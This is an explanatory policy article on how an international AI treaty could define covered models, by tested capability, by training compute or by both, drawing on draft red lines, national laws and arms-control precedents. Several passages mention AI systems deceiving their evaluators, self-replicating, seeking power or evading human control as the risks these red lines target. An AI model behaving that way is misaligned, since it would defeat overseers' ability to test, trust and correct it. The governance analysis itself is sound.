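# Defining covered AI models by what they can do: capability tests in an international agreement

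## What a capability-based definition is and why a treaty might need one

A capability-based legal definition covers an artificial intelligence (AI) model based on what the model can do rather than how its developer made it. In an international agreement on advanced AI, such a definition would determine which models the agreement's duties apply to. A clause might cover any model that, in tests, gives serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or any model that can copy itself to new computers without human help.

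An agreement binds its parties only if each can tell which models it covers, including its rivals' models. A promise to restrict "dangerous AI" commits states to very little, because each can sincerely believe that the dangerous models belong to someone else. A definition based on size or training method is clearer but may cover the wrong models. A definition based on capability covers models for the abilities that worry the parties, but it requires someone to test them.

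### The working vocabulary

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the model plus the interface, tools and filters around it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters legally, because duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach the firm that deploys it. The paper also makes a good case for aiming rules at models, since training establishes the dangerous capabilities and every system later built on the model inherits them.

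Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws use it as a stand-in for ability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour under stated conditions, which can greatly affect the result. Testers always run the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. They then try to draw out its best performance through better prompting, extra training or more computing time, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking exercise when asked once in a chat window may succeed when given a command line, a file for its notes and a hundred attempts. A failed test can therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not get it to. A treaty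 clause that refers only to "a model capable of X" leaves open how hard testers must try before concluding that a model cannot do X.

### Thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is the level of tested ability at which a model becomes covered. The developer's obligations then depend on its safeguards. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying thresholds that the most advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation. Under that approach, a developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold if filters, customer vetting and protection against theft reduce the danger enough. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, describes both thresholds and red lines, which are "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on uses and behaviours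 too dangerous to permit even with safeguards.

The explainer then divides red lines into two kinds. Some forbid people from using AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance. Others forbid the system itself from behaving in certain ways. For example, it must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, even if the user has found a way around its filters.

A red line can apply to a model's behaviour or to its capability, and drafters can easily leave unclear which they mean. A behavioural red line covers what a system will do with its safeguards in place, while a capability red line covers what the model could do if those safeguards failed or somebody removed them. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but reliably refuses to explain it would comply with the first and violate the second. Testers attack the safeguards to test behaviour and switch them off to test capability.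 Two states could sign a red line on "AI assistance with biological weapons" with different interpretations and discover the disagreement only when the first test results came in.

### Who has asked for such lines

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five, and calls the list non-exhaustive:

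- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to copy itself, or to create successors as capable as itself or more so, unless humans expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
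- **Cyberattacks.** No system should have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The list is uneven as draft treaty text. Three of the five lines concern what a system can do, the line on power seeking concerns its conduct, and the line on weapons concerns its effect on other people's abilities. Testers can measure that effect only by comparing what people can do with and without the model. The other four lines depend on the one about deception, because if a model can fool its examiners, none of the other test results can be trusted. The list also gives no numerical thresholds for the words that decide real cases ("unduly", "substantially", "serious", "consistently").

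In the statement, IDAIS wanted governments to begin immediately with domestic registration of models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Access to world markets would then depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met a common standard. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they would have to meet through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Placing the burden on developers means that an untested model is not yet allowed, whereas under an ordinary threshold it is only not yet covered.

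The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed eighteen months later. Campaigners launched it on 22 September 2025 with the support of over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. It calls on governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with all providers of advanced AI accountable to shared thresholds. The lines should be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text doesn't specify any particular red line or test, which probably helped it to collect signatures, but it left the difficult drafting to others.

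In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their discussion. They settled on seven risk domains, from manipulation and loss of control to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For loss of control, one recommendation was to set "capability-based stop-gaps", thresholds that would trigger automatic restrictions once a model reached certain milestones. The report describes these thresholds as "yet to be defined".

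Participants also objected that any cut-off for defining self-improvement will look arbitrary, because self-improvement is continuous and developers already use AI systems to train other AI systems. That is true, but an arbitrary limit can still work if everyone can measure compliance with it. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and drivers can obey them because they can read a speedometer. The parties to a treaty do not yet have an agreed way to measure self-improvement, and each has an interest in setting the limit just above its own best model.

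*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* offers a drafting method. Policymakers first set one boundary below which conduct is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly unacceptable, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This should work better for self-replication than for power seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions (though researchers disagree about whether existing models can already do it). The explainer is much less optimistic about compliance. It says developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay behind a given line, and concludes that they should in that case redesign their systems. A government with a large AI industry will read this as a proposal to halt most of that industry, which is one reason to expect states to prefer thresholds with safeguards over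 a long list of absolute lines.

### What the law contains so far

No treaty contains a capability-based definition of the models it covers. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It defines an AI system broadly, following the OECD's definition, and its duties on risk apply to AI systems in general.

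National law offers little more to copy. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, and recorded every relevant provision up to 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 13 an outcome and 24 a capability. None specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. One prohibition addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive hacking.

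Even where several jurisdictions worry about the same danger, their wording differs. On loss of control, four of them share no threshold or trigger: ethics instruments in the United Arab Emirates forbid systems from hurting or deceiving people autonomously, New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice obliges a developer not to proceed.

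The EU's AI Act comes closest to a capability-based definition. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to assess with technical tools and benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of compute.

Legislatures follow this pattern because they regulate what people do, and they already had criminal codes and online-safety laws to extend. The main argument for a capability clause is that a regulator can test for a capability before release, whereas a ban on a use or an outcome starts to work only after somebody has misbehaved or come to harm. That delay may be tolerable for a fraudulent video, but for a weapon of mass destruction it defeats the purpose of having a rule.

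The mapping has limits that matter for a treaty. It leaves out defence and national security, where some rules on weapons may well be unpublished, and the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Schwab and colleagues also report the view of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who is sceptical of international instruments. He thinks they cannot bind a US government intent on sovereignty over its own AI industry, and that other states would do better to govern how models are deployed. If he is right about the US government, a well-drafted definition will not help much.

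China has at least moved towards defining AI tools by what they can do at home. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) mentions, in its account of 4 December, a Beijing proposal for export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American side used the meeting to propose a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

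Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas days later, but the two governments described them in different terms. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". It is also unclear what counts as an incident, which an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* called one of the real questions. A hotline can work despite this vagueness because either side can simply call, but a duty not to build or release certain models has to specify which models it covers.

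Testing first came up on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported. Comparing methods is useful because common thresholds would need common tests, but it commits neither side to a result. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th of the month for the next round of the dialogue.

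Before that round, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and negotiations on one have not started.

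### From a named danger to a legal duty

A capability clause requires five steps, and if any one of them fails, the parties cannot say whether a given model is covered. The example here is a model's ability to give serious help with biological weapons.

1. **Name the capability.** The text must say whom the model helps (a novice, a trained biologist, a state laboratory), with which part of the work, and how much more than they could manage without it.
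2. **Choose the test.** One candidate is an uplift study, which compares people working alone with people working with the model. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two instruments, the EU's code of practice and a British document on evaluation methods.
3. **Appoint the tester.** Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in their sample, 90 provide for self-assessment. In a treaty, that would let each developer decide whether the treaty applied to it.
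4. **Judge the result.** If the study shows a gain slightly above the threshold, with a margin of error that reaches below it, the parties need a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the finding into "covered" or "not covered".
5. **Attach the legal effect.** A finding of "covered" might oblige a state to register the model, restrict its release or forbid it outright. Most testing bodies have no such power behind them today: eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

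## Choosing between capability, training compute and a combination

The five steps above assume that drafters have already chosen to define covered models by capability. Regulators more often start from training compute, and a treaty could do the same or combine the two. Drafters who use the term "frontier AI", the usual name for the most advanced models, would still have to choose a basis for defining it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and lists some based on a model's performance relative to others, on dangerous capabilities, on compute and on mixtures of these.

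### The case for capability

The parties to a treaty care about training compute only as an indicator of capability, and about capability only as an indicator of danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for a proxy and warns that such definitions tend to diverge from their purpose. A capability clause removes one of these proxies. It covers a model that gives a novice serious help with a pathogen, whether the developer used 10^26 operations to train it or a thousandth of that.

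Developers can build a strong model below a compute line in several ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further on chosen material), reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or have the finished model use far more computation on each answer. None of these lets a developer escape a capability clause, provided that testers examine the model in the form people will use. *Beyond Training* also compared the existing compute rules and found that none attaches any duty to inference, the running of a model after training.

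A capability clause also excludes harmless models. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a weather model, which a weapons treaty would not need to cover.

### The case for compute

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that others can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so a compute threshold does not cover universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

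Two honest testers can disagree about whether a model gives "serious help", but they should count the same number of training operations if they use the same records and counting rules.

Training compute also leaves physical traces that a rival state can look for, whereas a capability such as skill at chemistry does not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on these traces in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. They argue that a data centre with more than 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption.

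So far this advantage is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined compute rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and found that all of them rely on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to check that the figures are right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Under a treaty that copied these rules, each side would have to trust the other's companies. Outsiders can check compute only if the parties agree to give them access to the chips.

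### The timing problem

Compute has one further advantage that better tests cannot remove. It shows if one follows a single training run from the beginning:

1. **Before training.** The developer has chosen the data, the size of the model and a budget of operations. A compute clause can already apply. A capability clause cannot, because no model exists for anyone to test.
2. **During training.** The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Testers can examine these, but a checkpoint shows what the model can do today and leaves them guessing about what the rest of the training will add.
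3. **At the end of training.** Testers can now measure the capability. If the model crosses the threshold, the thing the parties feared already exists, as a file that its owner can copy, use in private or lose to a thief.
4. **Before release.** The state can still forbid the developer to offer the model to the public.

A capability clause alone can govern the release of a dangerous model but cannot stop the training that creates it. How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is a chatbot that coaches amateurs through making a poison, a ban on release prevents most of the harm. It does much less against a model that can copy itself, or one that a government wants for its own military. Scher and colleagues add that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, the authorities must control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which requires more intrusive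 monitoring.

Drafters could try covering any model that its developer *expects* to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities. They settle for compute as the available proxy. A compute threshold is also a forecast, though a crude one that drafters make once for everybody. Under an "expected capability" clause, each developer would forecast its own model's capabilities and would have an obvious interest in a low answer.

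### How quickly a compute line goes out of date

The drafters' forecast becomes less accurate every year because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor *g* each year, performance that takes *C* operations to reach today will take *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, matching the performance of today's 10^26 FLOP models would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. At a sixfold yearly gain, it would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would then miss models that perform as well as those it was written to cover but were trained with a ninth or a thirty-sixth of the compute.

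The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, which covered language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. That range is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. At those rates, a model matching the performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, a more than eightfold range. The sixfold case is slightly faster than the top of the estimated range and is best treated as a stress test.

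Drafters might respond by lowering the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, say to a third of its value each year. Because progress comes in jumps, the schedule would sometimes lag behind it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho's group that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. A fixed schedule would have taken about two years to match that.

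A fixed compute threshold also comes to cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months. More and more developers therefore cross any given threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, while efficient models fall below it.

### Three attempts at a text

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two definitions of the models that developers had to report, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out. One, based on capabilities, covered broadly trained, general models that show high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception.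 It also covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards. A treaty would also have to close the loopholes that these last two provisions address.

The other definition applied only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company could quickly check whether its model met this definition, but the order supplied no test for the capability description. The lower threshold for biological data is worth copying. A compute threshold can take some account of danger, as long as the drafters know in advance which kind of data makes a small model dangerous.

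The capability description also had a flaw, because it covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It would have excluded a small model that gave excellent help with nerve agents. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The version of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Similarity would be judged using common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

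The bill's definition fixes the level of performance at a date, so it still covers models that reach that level with less compute as training becomes more efficient. The words "reasonably be expected" also allow it to apply before a model is trained. But it measures general performance and does not measure weapons capabilities. The comparison was also awkward because, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the bill compared models with one that nobody was known to have trained.

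Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text replaced the performance test with a cost floor. To be covered, a model had to both use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train, as reasonably assessed by the developer at average cloud prices. A dollar figure presumably reassured small companies more than a phrase about benchmarks would have. At first the floor would not have exempted any models, because every training run of that size cost more than $100 million anyway. As computing became cheaper, it would have exempted more and more large models. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

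The May text was meant to avoid missing efficient models, while the final text was meant to exclude cheap ones. The second aim is nearly the opposite of what a treaty about weapons needs, because a dangerous model is no safer when it is cheap to make, and more people can afford to make it.

The MIRI draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for this, so the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

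The draft sets its limits in FLOP. It bans training above 10^24, requires notice and approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. For models that already existed when the agreement began, it caps further training at 10^23. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

The ban would immediately restrict training at a scale that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded by mid-2025. These models had used more than 10^24 operations, and they include the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold below the frontier as a buffer against algorithmic progress, but the buffer is temporary. With a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a 10^24 run would match the performance of today's 10^26 runs in a little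 over four years. With a sixfold gain, it would do so in about two and a half.

Capability tests serve two purposes in the draft. The agreement's technical body can test models from permitted runs to learn whether the FLOP thresholds need revising. It can also pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. A test result can therefore directly affect a developer, but only within limits already defined by compute.

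To keep those numbers meaningful, the draft restricts research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capabilities. They want to stop progress altogether, which is more than most governments want, but the same reasoning applies to any treaty that relies on compute alone. Its parties must keep lowering the compute threshold, restrict the research that makes lowering it necessary, or accept that the treaty covers less each year.

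They would also have to agree on an initial compute threshold, which is hard even though compute is easy to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of compute, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold range equals about six years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. The other four focus on verification and leave the number open.

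### "Or" and "and"

A treaty that uses both measures must specify whether a model has to meet one or both. If it joins them with "or", it covers any model that exceeds the compute threshold or shows the dangerous capability. Joining them with "and" excludes any model that falls short on either measure. The May version of SB 1047 used "or" and the final version used "and".

| Hypothetical model | Compute above 10^26 | Dangerous capability in tests | Either suffices | Both required |
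|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, not yet started | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Large, dangerous | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large, harmless | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small and efficient, dangerous | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small, dangerous, never tested | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

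Requiring a model to meet both a compute threshold and a capability threshold loses the main advantage of each. The combined test cannot cover a training run before it starts, as a compute threshold can, and it misses capable models trained with too little compute, which a capability threshold would cover. It appeals to legislators because it covers few models and puts little burden on industry.

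An "or" rule, which covers a model that meets either the compute or the capability test, is the better choice for a treaty. Its drawback is that it covers large harmless models, but drafters can reduce the burden on their developers by attaching different duties to the two tests. Crossing the compute threshold might only oblige a developer to declare the training run and submit the model for testing. Restrictions on training or release would depend on the test results. This is close to the filter that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a useful first screen, but insists that compute does not govern what happens after training.

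The last row of the table is harder to deal with, because a capability clause covers a small model only if somebody tests it, and nobody can test every small model in the world. The MIRI draft sets its compute threshold for monitoring a hundred times lower than its threshold for prohibition. A treaty could similarly set a low compute threshold for testing, then use the test results to decide which models are covered. A lower threshold would give testers more models to examine, so their capacity would limit how low it could be. Below the threshold, the parties would depend on intelligence services, whistleblowers and chance discoveries.

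### A definition that moves with the frontier

Some writers would avoid fixed levels altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance across a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, covers a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

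The attraction of covering models within a year of the leader is that nobody has to update a numerical threshold. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* describes the frontier under this approach as a moving capability boundary, so efficient and inefficient models with the same scores are treated alike. The group of covered developers also stays small, because only a few can keep that close to the leader.

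*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that its definition is based only on general capabilities. A specialised model that only designs toxins could be very dangerous and still score badly on a broad set of benchmarks. The paper also notes that regulators have more often used thresholds of compute, revenue or spending.

There are more serious objections to using this definition in a treaty. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen this year can still do so in two years, when it has fallen too far behind the best models to be covered. By then more people will probably have it. The parties would also need to know what the best model is, and a state with a secret military model would have strong reasons not to tell them. A developer starting a long training run could not be sure whether its model would be within a year of the best when training ended, which is another form of the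 timing problem.

A moving definition suits its original purpose of deciding which companies should face audits now. A treaty about specific dangers needs a fixed level of capability, like the one in the May text of SB 1047, that still applies when models can reach it with less compute.

### What experts said when asked

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how experts see the choice. Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts in September and October 2024. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

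Respondents agreed most strongly that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds, with an average score of 1.56. They supported having capability thresholds (1.13) more than basing some thresholds on training compute (0.28), even though the wish for verification might seem to favour compute. The statement on compute thresholds also divided them more than any other, with a standard deviation of 0.97. They were much more united in agreeing that compute alone should not be used to decide that a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), and mildly favoured using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68).

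The experts wanted verifiability most, yet they preferred capability, the measure that is harder to verify. They agreed that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (average 1.21), though private-sector respondents agreed less (0.667) than everyone else (1.455). The private sector also leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.167), while the others favoured it (0.788).

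Company staff may trust evaluations more because they run them and know what the evaluations can do. They may also prefer a measure that their own employers control. The survey results don't show how far either explanation is right, and the gap is based on a small group, since about a fifth of the respondents who gave their background came from the private sector. The survey also defined a capability threshold as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, so respondents who supported one did not necessarily support a clause based on capability alone.

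Even so, treaty negotiators would face a similar split. A government whose companies build the leading models has access to the tests and may be content to rely on them. A government without such companies sees only the reported results and has good reason to insist on a compute threshold as well, because its inspectors could count chips themselves.

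## What arms control and export control learned from performance limits

For decades, governments have agreed to performance limits, such as those on the range of missiles, the explosive yield of nuclear tests and the speed of computers. They have often argued less about where to set the limits than about how to measure performance. Five of these attempts, including two treaties that ended when the United States withdrew, are useful to anyone drafting a capability clause for AI.

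### Missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among governments that export missile technology. Its members apply the greatest restraint to rockets and drones that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) says the regime uses these two figures to define missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon.

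The regime began in 1987, but for fifteen years it neither defined "range" and "payload" nor explained how to calculate them. This mattered most for cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere on a jet engine. Thin air at altitude slows them less than dense air near the ground, so the same missile flies farther on the same fuel at high altitude, and a seller could report a shorter range without falsifying anything by calculating it at low altitude. France and the United Kingdom sold the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates and claimed that it complied because its range at sea level was under 300 km, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. The Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002) quotes Richard Speier, a former US defence official, as saying that some members defended exports by calculating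 range at inefficient altitudes, although the missiles would have exceeded the limit at better ones.

The members closed the gap at a meeting in Warsaw in September 2002 by adding definitions and methods of calculation to the regime's technical annex. The current version, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), sets these rules for range:

- Count the maximum distance that the design allows with a full load of fuel.
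- Ignore outside constraints, such as operating restrictions or the reach of a data link.
- For a rocket, assume the trajectory that gives the longest range, in a standard atmosphere with no wind.
- For a drone or cruise missile, assume a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude.

The definition of payload is even longer because it lists which parts count for each type of vehicle. On a cruise missile, for example, the structures that support the warhead count if removing them would not damage the missile's structural integrity.

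Range and payload also depend on each other, since a missile that carries less will fly further. A simplified formula for a short-range rocket, which ignores air resistance and assumes that the fuel burns instantly, is

*R* = (*u*² / *g*) × [ln((*s* + *p* + *f*) / (*s* + *p*))]²

where *R* is the range, *u* the speed of the exhaust, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *s*, *p* and *f* the masses of the structure, payload and fuel. Take a hypothetical missile with an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second, a 900 kg structure and 1,700 kg of fuel. It carries 700 kg about 283 km, which is within the limit. With 500 kg it reaches about 341 km, which is not. The seller could truthfully advertise only the first combination. The annex therefore tells governments to take the trade-off into account when they review an export.

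In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over transfers of technology for China's M-11 missile to Pakistan. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that the US would lift its sanctions on China, and that China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 km with a 500 kg payload. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that this covers any missile with enough energy to meet the threshold, regardless of its demonstrated or advertised range and payload. US Secretary of State Warren Christopher said that the phrase also covered missiles that could be modified to meet the threshold (Scherr, 1994, *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*).

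Washington and Beijing have once before agreed to define a dangerous technology by what it could do rather than by what its maker said about it. But in the joint statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the clause that sets the ban uses only the phrase "inherently capable". Both explanations of that phrase came from the American side, and they differ. The second covers a missile that lacks the energy today but would have it with a larger fuel tank, while the first does not.

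Once a limit is clear, manufacturers design products to fall just under it. Russia's Iskander ballistic missile has a range of 400 to 500 km, while the export version reaches 280 km with a 480 kg payload, according to *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Both export figures are just under the MTCR's limits, and the trade publication Army Technology says that Russia designed this version to meet the guidelines. The limit still reduced the range of the missile that foreign buyers got.

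The MTCR's figures have been harder to apply to modern drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* reports that in July 2020 the US announced it would treat some large drones, none faster than 800 km/h, as part of the regime's less sensitive category. The Biden administration kept the policy, and in September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a member can keep the 300 km threshold but change how it treats systems that exceed it.

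### Nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the US and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive force) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine report in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it hardly affected the American weapons programme.

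American seismologists estimated the yield of a Soviet test in two steps. They measured its magnitude from the seismic waves that reached stations around the world, then converted magnitude into yield with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *M* is the magnitude and *q* the yield in kilotons. They had fitted the constants *A* and *B* to explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara.

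The rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada unless seismologists correct for the difference. Seismologists had known about this problem since at least 1965, when the US set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the formula used for Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

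Even so, when the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested. They wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, even though this meant they would overestimate some legal ones. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

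The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found little to support the accusation. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. If a country often tests close to the limit, estimation error will make some legal tests appear to exceed it.

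US officials also described the uncertainty misleadingly. They said the seismic method was accurate to within a "factor of two", which means that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of them told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at up to 300 kilotons and pass. But random error is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. A 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of reading below the 150-kiloton limit, and five such tests in a row have about one chance in 2,500 of all doing so, so repeated cheating would probably be noticed.

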